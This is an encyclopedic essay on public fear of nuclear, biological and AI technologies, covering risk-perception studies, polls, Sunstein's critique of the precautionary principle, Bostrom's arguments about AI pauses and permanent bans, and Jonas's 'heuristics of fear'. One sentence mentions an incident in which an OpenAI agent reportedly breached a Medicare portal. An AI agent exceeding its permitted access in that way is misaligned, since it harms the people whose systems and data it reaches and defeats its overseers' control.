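# Public fear of technology as a risk in managing nuclear, biological and AI dangers

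## What public fear of technology is and how it is measured

Public fear of a technology is widespread worry about it or aversion to it, whether or not the danger warrants that reaction. Nuclear power, genetically engineered food and artificial intelligence have all caused such fear. Researchers began to measure it around 1970, when planners wanted to know how much danger people would accept from large new technological systems.

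Public fear of a technology affects safety because frightened people press for inspections, stricter rules and bans. A ban keeps in use whatever the new technology would have replaced, which may also be dangerous. Some writers think that a society can make itself less safe by fearing dangerous technologies, and that this happens often. Others answer that public fear reflects dangers and values that experts miss. A third group doubts that fear explains much after accounting for costs, interests and distrust. All three groups need a way to define the fear, measure it and judge whether it is excessive.

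"Technophobia" means fear of a technology out of proportion to the evidence of its danger. Calling a fear technophobia therefore assumes that it is excessive, which is often what people disagree about.

### Four things people call technophobia

In psychology journals, "technophobia" mostly refers to nervousness about using devices. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Fear-Specific Technophobia as a Mediator*, trace the term to research on computer anxiety. They surveyed 212 Chinese adults aged 55 and over about fear of personal failure (using a device wrongly and looking incompetent), fear of inconvenience (effort that outweighs the benefits) and discomfort when a machine replaces a person. *Technophobia and Its Associated Factors Among Registered Nurses in China* uses a questionnaire with statements such as "I feel anxious when I have to use new communication devices" and adds the answers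 up to a score between 13 and 65. *A multidimensional structure of digital anxiety in older people* describes how other researchers have broadened the term to cover unease about technological change in general. This research reveals little about how people view reactors or engineered viruses, and someone with the lowest score on the nurses' questionnaire could still be afraid of nuclear war.

Some people say they oppose a technology on moral grounds, whatever its risks and benefits. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed a sample of Americans that matched the population on gender, age and income. Of these, 64% opposed genetic modification of food, and 71% of those opponents agreed it should be prohibited no matter the risks and benefits. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, used nationally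 representative samples in Europe and reports a higher share of such opponents, at 93.1% in France and 87.4% in Germany. If these people mean what they say, no safety study could change their minds. However, a reply, *No Absolutism Here* (2016), reports that perceived harm accounted for 30 times more of the variation in the "absolutists'" moral judgements than disgust did. On that reading, people who agree to "no matter the risks" are still thinking about the risks, and evidence might persuade them. The reply has a point, because agreeing with a survey statement about a hypothetical case has no consequences for the respondent.

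Another kind of fear is distrust of whoever runs the technology. Walter's *There's More to Technophobia Than the Fear of Technology* describes a 2015 Chapman University survey of 1,541 American adults, in which three of the five most common fears were cyberterrorism, government data-tracking and corporate data-tracking. The two tracking fears are at least as much about the people holding the data as about the computers, so someone with these fears might accept the same technology if someone else ran it.

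Finally, a person may simply think the danger is large, either because an accident seems likely or because it would be terrible. This belief is like a forecast, so evidence can directly support or weaken it. In practice the four are mixed, often in one person, and a poll that records only "worried" cannot distinguish them.

### From accident records to rating scales

In a 1969 article, the American engineer Chauncey Starr made the first well-known attempt to measure which risks a society accepts. He plotted deaths from various activities against estimates of their benefits, without surveying anyone. He assumed that accident statistics already showed what trade-offs people had settled on, an approach economists call revealed preference. Otway and Cohen (1975) quote his main results in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept "voluntary" risks roughly 1,000 times greater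 than "involuntary" ones, and the acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so that people would accept eight times the risk for double the benefit.

The famous 1,000-fold figure is fragile, though the idea that people tolerate more risk when they choose it has held up much better. Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's data and found that voluntary risk rose with roughly the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with roughly the sixth. The two curves therefore cross, and the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit. The involuntary curve rested on four points. Starr had no benefit figure for one of them, natural hazards. For another, electric power, he had assumed a benefit of about $1,000 per person, while an equally reasonable method gave about $100.

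Death statistics do not record how people saw the risks they faced. Starr classed motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, but Americans who rated them in 2013 considered them somewhat more voluntary than involuntary.

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, therefore asked people directly. Their participants, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's risk of death and others its benefit to society, giving the lowest item a 10 and scaling the rest against it. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable or how many times safer it ought to be. Finally, they rated each risk on nine seven-point scales, such as whether people take it on voluntarily, whether skill can avert it, whether it is new, and whether it kills people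 one at a time or many at once. Psychologists call this the psychometric approach.

The nine ratings overlapped heavily. For instance, people tend to dread the risks they think are fatal. The researchers reduced the nine ratings to two dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. The first, dread, covered risks that are catastrophic, deadly and frightening at gut level. The second, unfamiliarity, which the researchers labelled "unknown risk", covered risks that are new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed.

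Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. People ranked the risks in almost the same order as 35 years earlier (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be an identical order), and the same two factors explained the ranking. Dread had more influence than before, and it now reflected more of how involuntary and uncontrollable a risk seemed. Nuclear power stood out in the average ratings.

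| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 | 4.32 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Kills singly to kills many at once | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 | 3.19 |
| Common to dreaded | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| Known to science to unknown | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.15 | 2.40 |

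Participants rated nuclear power the most dreaded, least controllable, least voluntary and newest of the 30 items, even though the first plants had opened decades earlier. They rated X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as an ordinary medical risk. They thought scientists understood both about equally well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The list of 30 did not include genetic engineering. When Slovic mapped a longer list of 81 hazards in 1987, DNA technology ranked near the top for unfamiliarity but well below nuclear accidents for dread. The two technologies frighten people in somewhat different ways, so there is no reason to expect the same reassurance to work for both.

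A high fear rating does not by itself show that the public wants action, such as a ban. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that nuclear power ranked second in perceived risk, with a score of 64, behind handguns at 77. The same respondents wanted nuclear power to be about 2.5 times safer, but they wanted motor vehicles, which scored only 50, to be nearly 8 times safer, and they wanted almost no change to handguns. In 1978, the items people rated as riskier were also the ones they most wanted made safer, but by 2013 that relationship had weakened and was no longer statistically significant. Both samples were small and leaned liberal, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

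### Judging by feeling

One influential explanation for such ratings is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by a single overall feeling about it, good or bad. People often see technologies they consider riskier as less beneficial, although in reality risk and benefit should be unrelated or rise together, because people are unlikely to tolerate something both dangerous and useless.

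Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea in two ways. They first had 54 Australian students rate 23 items for risk and benefit, giving half the students only 5.2 seconds per item. Time pressure leaves less room for analysis, so it should make people rely more on feeling. The correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.12, close to zero, among students without the time limit and −0.37 among those with it.

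The other experiment tested cause and effect. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read short texts that covered only risks or only benefits, and then gave their ratings again. A text about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits. Information about high benefits likewise tended to lower the perceived risk. However, only about half the texts shifted the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%.

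Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The pattern held, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. They also point out that neither experiment shows that feeling causes the pattern. Perhaps people reason that a useful technology must have had careful engineers, or perhaps they give their overall opinion of the technology whichever question they are asked. In the 1978 study and its 2013 repeat, where separate groups judged risk and benefit, the two were essentially unrelated across the 30 items. The inverse relation may appear only when the same person judges both.

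If someone rates a technology as very risky, part of that rating may be a dislike that has nothing to do with accidents. A campaign about accident rates would not address that dislike.

### What polls pick up

Most of what governments and companies know about public fear comes from opinion polls, which are cruder than the rating studies. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys on AI. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer between "more concerned" and "more excited", 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, the negative share was similar, with 55% choosing harm and 34% choosing good. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans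 under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

A poll's wording also determines which kind of fear it records. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) separates three questions that headlines tend to merge: how concerned people are about particular outcomes of AI, whether they support its further development, and whether they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. None of these measures how likely respondents think a disaster is. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) warns that averages can also hide differences within a population. A middling score can come from a population that is mildly uneasy throughout or from one split between the alarmed and the indifferent, and the two would respond to a new policy quite differently.

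### When is a fear out of proportion?

The usual way to judge whether a fear is too large is to compare it with the expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose an old power source kills 100 people every year through air pollution. A new source is clean in normal operation, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people. Its expected harm is 100,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. If fear of an accident keeps the old source running, the country avoids 10 expected deaths a year but accepts 100 from pollution. This is a risk-risk trade-off, in which reducing one danger increases another. A person who considers only the 100,000 deaths and ignores the 1 in 10,000 chance is showing what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect.

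Whether the frightened public was right to refuse the new source depends on the probability of the accident. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, expected deaths are the same for both sources, at 100 a year. If it is 1 in 100, expected deaths from the new source rise to 1,000 a year, and the public was right to refuse it.

Statisticians can count the deaths from an old source of danger, which gives a starting point for judging whether people's fear is warranted, but a low count may itself be a result of that fear. *Risky Business*, an essay on how people handle danger, reports that child deaths on British roads are about a third of the 1922 figure, and attributes the fall to parents now thinking the streets too dangerous to let children out. Similarly, the reassuring text that Finucane and colleagues showed their students attributed nuclear power's good record partly to heavy federal regulation.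 A clean record therefore doesn't prove that the worry was needless, because the record might have been worse without it.

The new source belongs to the class of catastrophic risks, those that could do harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Suppose it runs for 50 years without the accident. The chance of that is 99.5% if the yearly probability of an accident is 1 in 10,000, 95% if it is 1 in 1,000, and still 61% if it is 1 in 100. Fifty safe years are therefore weak evidence of whether the technology is ten times safer than the old one or ten times more dangerous. Ruling out a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without an accident. A fleet of 400 similar plants could accumulate that many plant-years in 75 years. Analysts cannot pool observations this way for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, because there is only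 one world to observe. They have to estimate the probability from near misses, component failures, comparisons and expert opinion, and critics can fairly challenge each of these.

Anyone who claims that public fear is disproportionate therefore needs an estimate of the danger, with its range of error, that does not depend on how frightened people are. They must also show that the public's beliefs or behaviour, not just its feelings, go beyond what even the most pessimistic estimate in that range would justify. The comparison must also allow for values. Someone who minds an imposed risk more than a chosen one, or 1,000 deaths in a day more than 1,000 spread over a year, has not miscalculated. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses the complaint that officials overreact to rare, conspicuous dangers such as nuclear power and do too little about cars, diet and smoking.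 Figures on lives saved per dollar can show that such a pattern exists, but calling it a mistake also requires an argument that every death should count the same however it comes about.

An accuser can sometimes overcome these obstacles when the danger is cars or smoking, but the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is often so uncertain that almost any level of worry falls within the range of error. If a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight. Accident records can't show which of these chances is right, so two people can differ a thousandfold over how much worry is due without either having misread the evidence.

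## The case that public fear is itself a risk

One can argue that public fear is dangerous without settling how large the feared danger is, because frightened people demand action that can hurt people too. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) is the best-known statement of this argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has extended it to AI, where he worries that fear could end in a ban that nobody ever lifts. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that constant talk of doom makes people give up.

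### Losing sight of the odds

Sunstein calls the underlying problem "misfearing". In *Misfearing* (2006), he defines this as being afraid when there is no significant danger, or neglecting serious risks. He blames the limits of ordinary human reasoning for both, so his theory doesn't predict that the public always fears technology too much.

One of those limits is probability neglect, or ignoring the odds. In an experiment that Sunstein cites, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was a $20 penalty at the same odds, the median answers were $1 and $18. People considered the odds of losing money but mostly ignored the odds of pain. The shocks were hypothetical, so the experiment shows a tendency but not how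 strongly it affects voters thinking about a reactor.

People also judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. In Sunstein's example, air crashes worry the public far more than heat waves do. In a 1999 law review article, he and the economist Timur Kuran described how this habit can reinforce itself in an "availability cascade". Some people take repetition of a warning as evidence for it, while others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. The warning then looks better supported than it is, which brings more coverage and persuades more people.

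Sunstein suspects that governments are prone to cascades too. Versions of the precautionary principle appear in at least 14 international documents, and he thinks countries kept adopting it partly because others had and because refusing would have made them look indifferent to the environment. But a true warning can set off a cascade as easily as a false one, so a cascade is weak evidence for or against the danger being real.

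### When caution forbids everything

Sunstein's most original argument, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is against the strong version of that principle, under which any plausible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Some campaigners have asked for roughly that. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that activities with a risk of significant damage should not go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur. Sunstein does not object to weak versions, such as the statement in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

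Suppose a regulator applies the strong version of the precautionary principle to a new heart drug. The drug might have a rare, fatal side effect, so the principle forbids approving it. But patients might die of heart disease without the drug, so the principle also forbids keeping it off the market. Approving it for only some patients exposes one group to the side effect and the other to the disease, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

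People nevertheless feel that the precautionary principle tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that this is because they look at only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a gain they never had, so a death caused by a drug weighs more with them than a death the drug would have prevented. They tend to think that nature is kind. They also look at one problem at a time and miss a rule's effects elsewhere. Differences between countries fit this explanation fairly well. Neither Europe nor the United States is more cautious in general. Europe has been stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, and the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations.

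The argument is sound, but people often conclude too much from it. It shows that the advice to "be careful" is no help in choosing between two dangers, but not that a frightened public chooses the wrong one. If the heart drug would kill more people than the disease, keeping it off the market is right, even if people demanded it out of fear. Sunstein himself thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. He also finds the European Commission's official version of the precautionary principle mostly sensible, because it calls for proportionate measures and an examination of costs and benefits.

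Sunstein recommends replacing the strong precautionary principle with close attention to costs and benefits, a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, and "libertarian paternalism", which means steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are obvious candidates for the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, so his case against precaution is weakest for the technologies that could cause the worst disasters.

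Kuran and Sunstein also proposed the most contested of the remedies, new government structures that would insulate civil servants from mass demands for regulation. This insulation could also let agencies ignore legitimate complaints. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that expert cost-benefit analysis hides the conflicts of values behind regulatory decisions.

### How fear could leave people less safe

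The simplest way fear can increase danger is by leading people to use a worse substitute. For example, a polluting power source may stay in use because people fear a cleaner one. Sunstein warns that generous safety margins can have this effect when they lead people to switch to more dangerous products. In these cases, the feared technology and its substitute both cause harm that actually occurs somewhere, so researchers have a reasonable chance of counting and comparing the harms.

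Deaths are much harder to count when fear delays a technology that would have protected people, because death records don't show who would have survived with it. An opinion piece in The Daily Beast, *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, claims that exaggerated worries about biotechnology worsened malnutrition in poor countries and killed millions. Any such figure depends on how many people would have used the technology and how well it would have worked, which nobody could observe.

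Fear may also misdirect effort. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is "safety theater", in which badly designed rules add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the real risks.

In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, written after an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, Korman (2026) similarly argued that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making the more mundane danger worse. However, he blames the companies' fears, not the public's. The breach is also odd evidence that people worried about more powerful AI are worrying about the wrong thing, because it is the kind of event they expect.

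Fear of a danger can lead governments to build weapons or go to war. Pinker's examples are the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, which he says began with fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Public fear was as much a tool for promoting the invasion as a cause of it, since the government itself created much of that fear. Pinker quotes President George W. Bush's warning that proof might come as a mushroom cloud.

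Several entries on Bostrom's list concern developers who carry on when others stop. Work might continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. If a pause exempts national security, work might shift from civilian companies to the military, which would be less open about it and more interested in destructive uses. An international agreement might not help, because each party could gain by cheating and would suspect the others of doing so. Even a failed campaign could draw attention to AI's strategic value and so speed up the race.

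Fear can also divide people. Bostrom suggests that some campaigners might turn violent, and that AI companies might unite against their critics, play down the risks and sideline the researchers who worry about them. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a broadly similar backlash in September 2026, when Twitter users began accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston also argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of this backlash. If so, the warnings were only part of the cause, since companies that stand to lose money from regulation have reason to fight it anyway.

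Warnings can also lose credibility. If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the next warning will be easier to dismiss. A pause that comes too early and seems pointless would have the same effect.

A successful pause in AI development could create risks of its own. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce it and push the world toward totalitarianism. Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would leap ahead when the pause ended, before society had any experience with the systems in between. A recession might make people more inclined to fight over existing wealth. A short pause might also harden into a "permaban".

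These harms should not all be added together, because some rule out others. A permanent worldwide ban, for example, would keep the work from moving abroad and careless rivals from getting ahead. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the 14 outcomes, and he notes that even an unsuccessful campaign might bring more money for safety research. Most of the list would also apply to a pause ordered by a calm committee of experts. The list mainly gives reasons to design a pause carefully, and it counts against public fear only to the extent that frightened people design pauses badly.

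### A ban that never ends

Bostrom had raised the possibility of a permanent ban in a 2023 interview with Florence Read of the British magazine UnHerd. He said that attention to the risks of AI might overshoot and leave the world in "a permafrost", in which advanced AI is never developed. AI might become so stigmatised, he said, that nobody could say anything positive about it, and a "big stampede" of criticism could then lead to something close to a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, but more likely than it had seemed a year earlier.

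Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers both extinction and getting stuck permanently in a condition far worse than the one people could have reached. He believes that a really great future requires developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, at some point. If he is right, the stagnation caused by a permanent ban on it would be an existential catastrophe even if the ban killed nobody. Someone who thinks people could flourish for a million years with good medicine and clean energy would see such a ban as only a missed opportunity.

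The Daily Beast misleadingly described Bostrom's comments as an "about-face". He told Read that the best level of concern was "slightly greater than what we currently have", so he wanted people to become somewhat more worried, but only up to a point.

A permanent ban would have to cover every country capable of building advanced AI and survive every change of government, and a single defector could end it. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a permafrost between 1% and 10%, assuming the technology isn't too difficult and civilisation lasts at least a few more decades. He also quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. Bensinger agreed that overshooting is a real risk but thought it far smaller than the risk of doing too little. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer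 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

By 2026 Bostrom was arguing more directly for going ahead. The summary of a May interview, Thompson's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?*, describes him as believing that "we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation." Under many of the assumptions in his 2026 paper, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. That paper considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die during a long wait. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations could accept a delay of centuries if it lowered the risk enough, as Bostrom himself pointed out in 2003. This assumes that the delay eventually ends and that nothing else destroys civilisation in the meantime.

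### Which technology should come first?

Bostrom doubts that civilisation could safely wait that long, because other dangerous technologies will arrive. He told Read that he would like to see AI before any radical revolution in biotechnology. If AI came last, humanity would first have to survive advanced synthetic biology and then advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. He thinks either might kill everyone. But if AI came first and went well, he thinks it would deal with the other two dangers, so humanity would face one great risk instead of three.

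Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three technologies has a 10% chance of causing extinction when it arrives. If AI comes last, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the total risk is about 27%. If AI comes first and removes the other two risks, the total is 10%.

That comparison ignores the main reason to delay AI, which is to make it safer. Suppose that waiting cuts the risk from AI to 2%. The total risk with AI last is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98), or about 21%. Developing AI first is still safer if early AI carries a 10% risk, but more dangerous if it carries a 25% risk. The table, which uses invented numbers throughout, shows how the break-even point moves as the assumptions change.

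| Assumptions | Total risk, AI first | Total risk, AI last | Early AI risk at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting leaves the AI risk at 10% | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Waiting cuts the AI risk to 2% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Waiting cuts the AI risk to 2%, and early AI only halves the other two risks | 19% | 21% | 12% |
| Waiting cuts the AI risk to 2%, and early AI does nothing about the other two risks | 27% | 21% | 2% |
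| Waiting cuts the AI risk to 2%, and the other two risks are only 1% each | 10% | 4% | 4% |

Even if waiting made AI perfectly safe, biotechnology and nanotechnology would still carry a combined risk of 19%, which is worse than the 10% risk of developing AI early. The result depends much less on progress in AI safety than on how dangerous those two technologies are and whether early AI would remove their dangers. Waiting is safer if each carries a risk of 1% instead of 10%, or if early AI provides no protection against them.

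If a five-year pause ends before the other two technologies arrive, AI still comes first, but with a lower risk. The ordering argument is therefore an argument against long delays, and Bostrom himself says that people need some time to prepare for AI.

The technologies may not arrive one at a time. Bostrom (2026) warns that AI systems just short of human level could enable more people to make new and more lethal bioweapons. In that case, developing AI faster would bring the biological danger sooner.

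There is no agreed figure for the risk from early AI. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. If that range applied to early AI, then under the assumptions in the table's second row, the two orders would be about equally dangerous at one in five, and waiting would be safer at one in three.

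In Bostrom's argument, whether public fear does harm depends on which technology it slows. Fear that slows AI but not biotechnology lets dangerous biotechnology arrive before advanced AI, which is the order he wants to avoid. A public that feared engineered viruses more than AI would help produce the order he prefers, by slowing dangerous biotechnology instead.

### Does talk of doom make people give up?

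Alarm might do harm even if it never changes a law. In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that people have a limited supply of money, brainpower and anxiety, so worrying about exotic disasters leaves less attention for nuclear war and climate change. He thought fatalism was the greatest danger, because people who believe humanity is doomed may see no point in making sacrifices to save it. His evidence was a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the grim outlook meant people should focus on themselves and their loved ones.

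This is weak evidence. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed people only once, so their results can't show whether talk of doom made respondents turn inward. They also reported that almost 80% of all respondents agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future. About half agreed with the grim statement, so roughly three in ten or more must have agreed with both. Evidently people can be gloomy about the future and still say they want to change it. Pinker's essay also quotes a New York Times line that "humanity is screwed", but he later explained in *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) that he had used it only to introduce the subject of fatalism.

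Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, thinks that fear can motivate people. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres looks for data to support a related claim in Pinker's book that fear of collapse makes Americans unhappy, and finds none. Torres suggests that worried people may fly less, donate more and vote for politicians who think beyond the next election. Fear about the future drove Torres to work on the subject, but that is one person's experience and probably not a typical one. A proper test would randomly show people alarming or hopeful messages and record what they did.

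Pinker and Torres also disagree about whether the "Y2K bug" was a false alarm. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and in the 1990s experts warned that systems would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion preparing, and very little went wrong. Pinker regards the episode as a panic, because many countries and small businesses that made no preparations had no problems either. Torres cites a documentary in which Retro Report concluded that much of the worry was overblown but some was legitimate, and credited the Y2K work with helping financial markets to reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pinker's comparison is the better evidence, since it gives some idea of what would have happened without the repairs. Still, some of those who did nothing may have been running software that its suppliers had already fixed.

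Telling people to save their worry for the real dangers only helps if someone knows which dangers are real. In 2018 Pinker compared the threat of annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replies that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated the technology. Alexander says that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would overcome their mistakes in simple arithmetic. By October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This record doesn't refute Pinker on extinction, since greater capability doesn't necessarily make an AI murderous, but it does give people a reason to be wary of his ranking of the dangers.

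Other writers see false alarms as the normal reaction to new technology and call them "technopanics". Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in 2013 that inflated fears about the internet and other information technology were encouraging precautionary rules that would hold back innovation. A list of past panics, however persuasive, doesn't show how often alarm about a new technology turns out to be false, because it leaves out the alarms that were justified and the dangers that people noticed too late. Sunstein's 2003 article cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly, including asbestos, sulphur dioxide and DES, a hormone drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women. A review of *Laws of Fear* in the magazine America puts annual American deaths from industrial toxins at more than 60,000.

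## The case that public fear is a guide to danger and a democratic check

If governments were slow to act against asbestos, a more frightened public might have saved lives. Defenders of public fear usually claim more than this. Some think that fear shows people what they value, or alerts them to an injustice that a count of deaths leaves out. Others point out that ordinary people sometimes know things that experts miss. Some also argue on democratic grounds that the people who will bear a risk should have a say in it, even if they don't understand the science.

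### Consulting our fears first

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear an unusually prominent role in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought modern technology let people irreversibly damage the whole planet before they could know what they were doing. He therefore wanted decision-makers faced with credible forecasts of both success and disaster to give priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis".

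Jonas called the method behind this rule the "heuristics of fear" (a heuristic is an aid to discovery). People often don't notice what they value until they imagine losing it. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his remark that "we know much sooner what we do not want than what we want". For example, someone with no opinion on human genetic engineering might be horrified by the thought of parents ordering a child to a specification, and learn from that horror that they care about accepting children as they come.

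Jonas weighted the two forecasts unequally because a society that gives up a benefit can look for another one later, but an extinct society can't correct its mistake. Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of making everyone twice as well off and a 1% chance of killing everyone. If today's welfare counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the expected welfare from going ahead is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, which is higher than today's. Jonas would still refuse the gamble, because he thought nobody has the right to bet the existence of humanity, however good the odds.

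The rule "prefer the bad forecast" gives no guidance when both choices come with a forecast of doom, which is Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle. Bostrom thinks that giving up AI would leave humanity to face engineered viruses without its help, and if he is right, the rule can't settle whether to build it. The rule is clear only when one option threatens everybody and the others don't, and in that case Sunstein also wants special caution. It also needs a minimum standard of plausibility, or anyone could block a technology by making up a story in which it ends the world.

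Jonas thought most people felt too little concern for distant generations, and that they had a duty to imagine the long-term effects of technology and develop a fitting fear of them. Someone who is terrified of a nearby reactor but indifferent to people living in 2300 has not met that duty. Jonas did not treat people's existing fears as evidence of danger, so his argument supports actual public opinion less than one might expect.

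It is also doubtful whether that fear would make people act. Jonas said he meant a fear that encourages action, not one that prevents it. In *한스 요나스의 책임 윤리에서 “공포의 발견법”의 실효성 문제와 보완책*, the Korean philosopher 배 (2023) sympathises with Jonas's ethics but doubts that fear is an effective way to put it into practice on environmental problems. 배 also cites the philosopher Im Hong-bin's objection that responsibility need not involve apocalyptic fear. Jonas's own model of responsibility was a parent, and most parents look after their children out of affection, without needing to imagine a catastrophe.

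Hans Jonas's politics make him an awkward ally for democrats. Scholars generally credit him with laying the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, though he never used the term, according to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014). But he also wondered whether averting an ecological disaster might require a benign tyranny, or a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen reads these remarks as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing willingly before someone forces them to. Even if that reading is right, a government that is allowed to frighten people with falsehoods for the public good cannot treat their fear as evidence of danger.

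### Unfairness that a death count leaves out

The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser argues in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) that emotions such as fear, indignation and sympathy help people perceive the moral side of a risk, including who benefits, who bears the danger and whether those people agreed to it.

Suppose two chemical plants each kill one person every ten years on average. One endangers only workers who took the job for extra pay. The other endangers a village that was not consulted and gets nothing from the plant. The two are equally bad by a count of deaths, but that count leaves out consent and benefit, and the villagers' anger is a response to their absence. Roeser's account fits the rating studies, in which dread partly reflected how involuntary a risk seemed.

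In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, the American legal scholar Kahan similarly argues, drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that fear is the right response when something a person values is under threat, just as anger is the right response to disrespect. He also cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion had trouble recognising what might affect the things they cared about and had little motivation to respond. If that is right, a regulator who felt nothing would probably be a worse judge of risk.

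This shows that good judgement needs emotion, but not that any particular emotion is accurate. People need their eyes to see and still fall for optical illusions. Indignation is also more plausibly a form of moral perception than fear is, because whether fear is fitting depends partly on the size of the danger, which is a matter of fact. No moral truth makes a 1% chance of an electric shock equal to a 99% chance, yet people would pay almost as much to avoid the first as the second.

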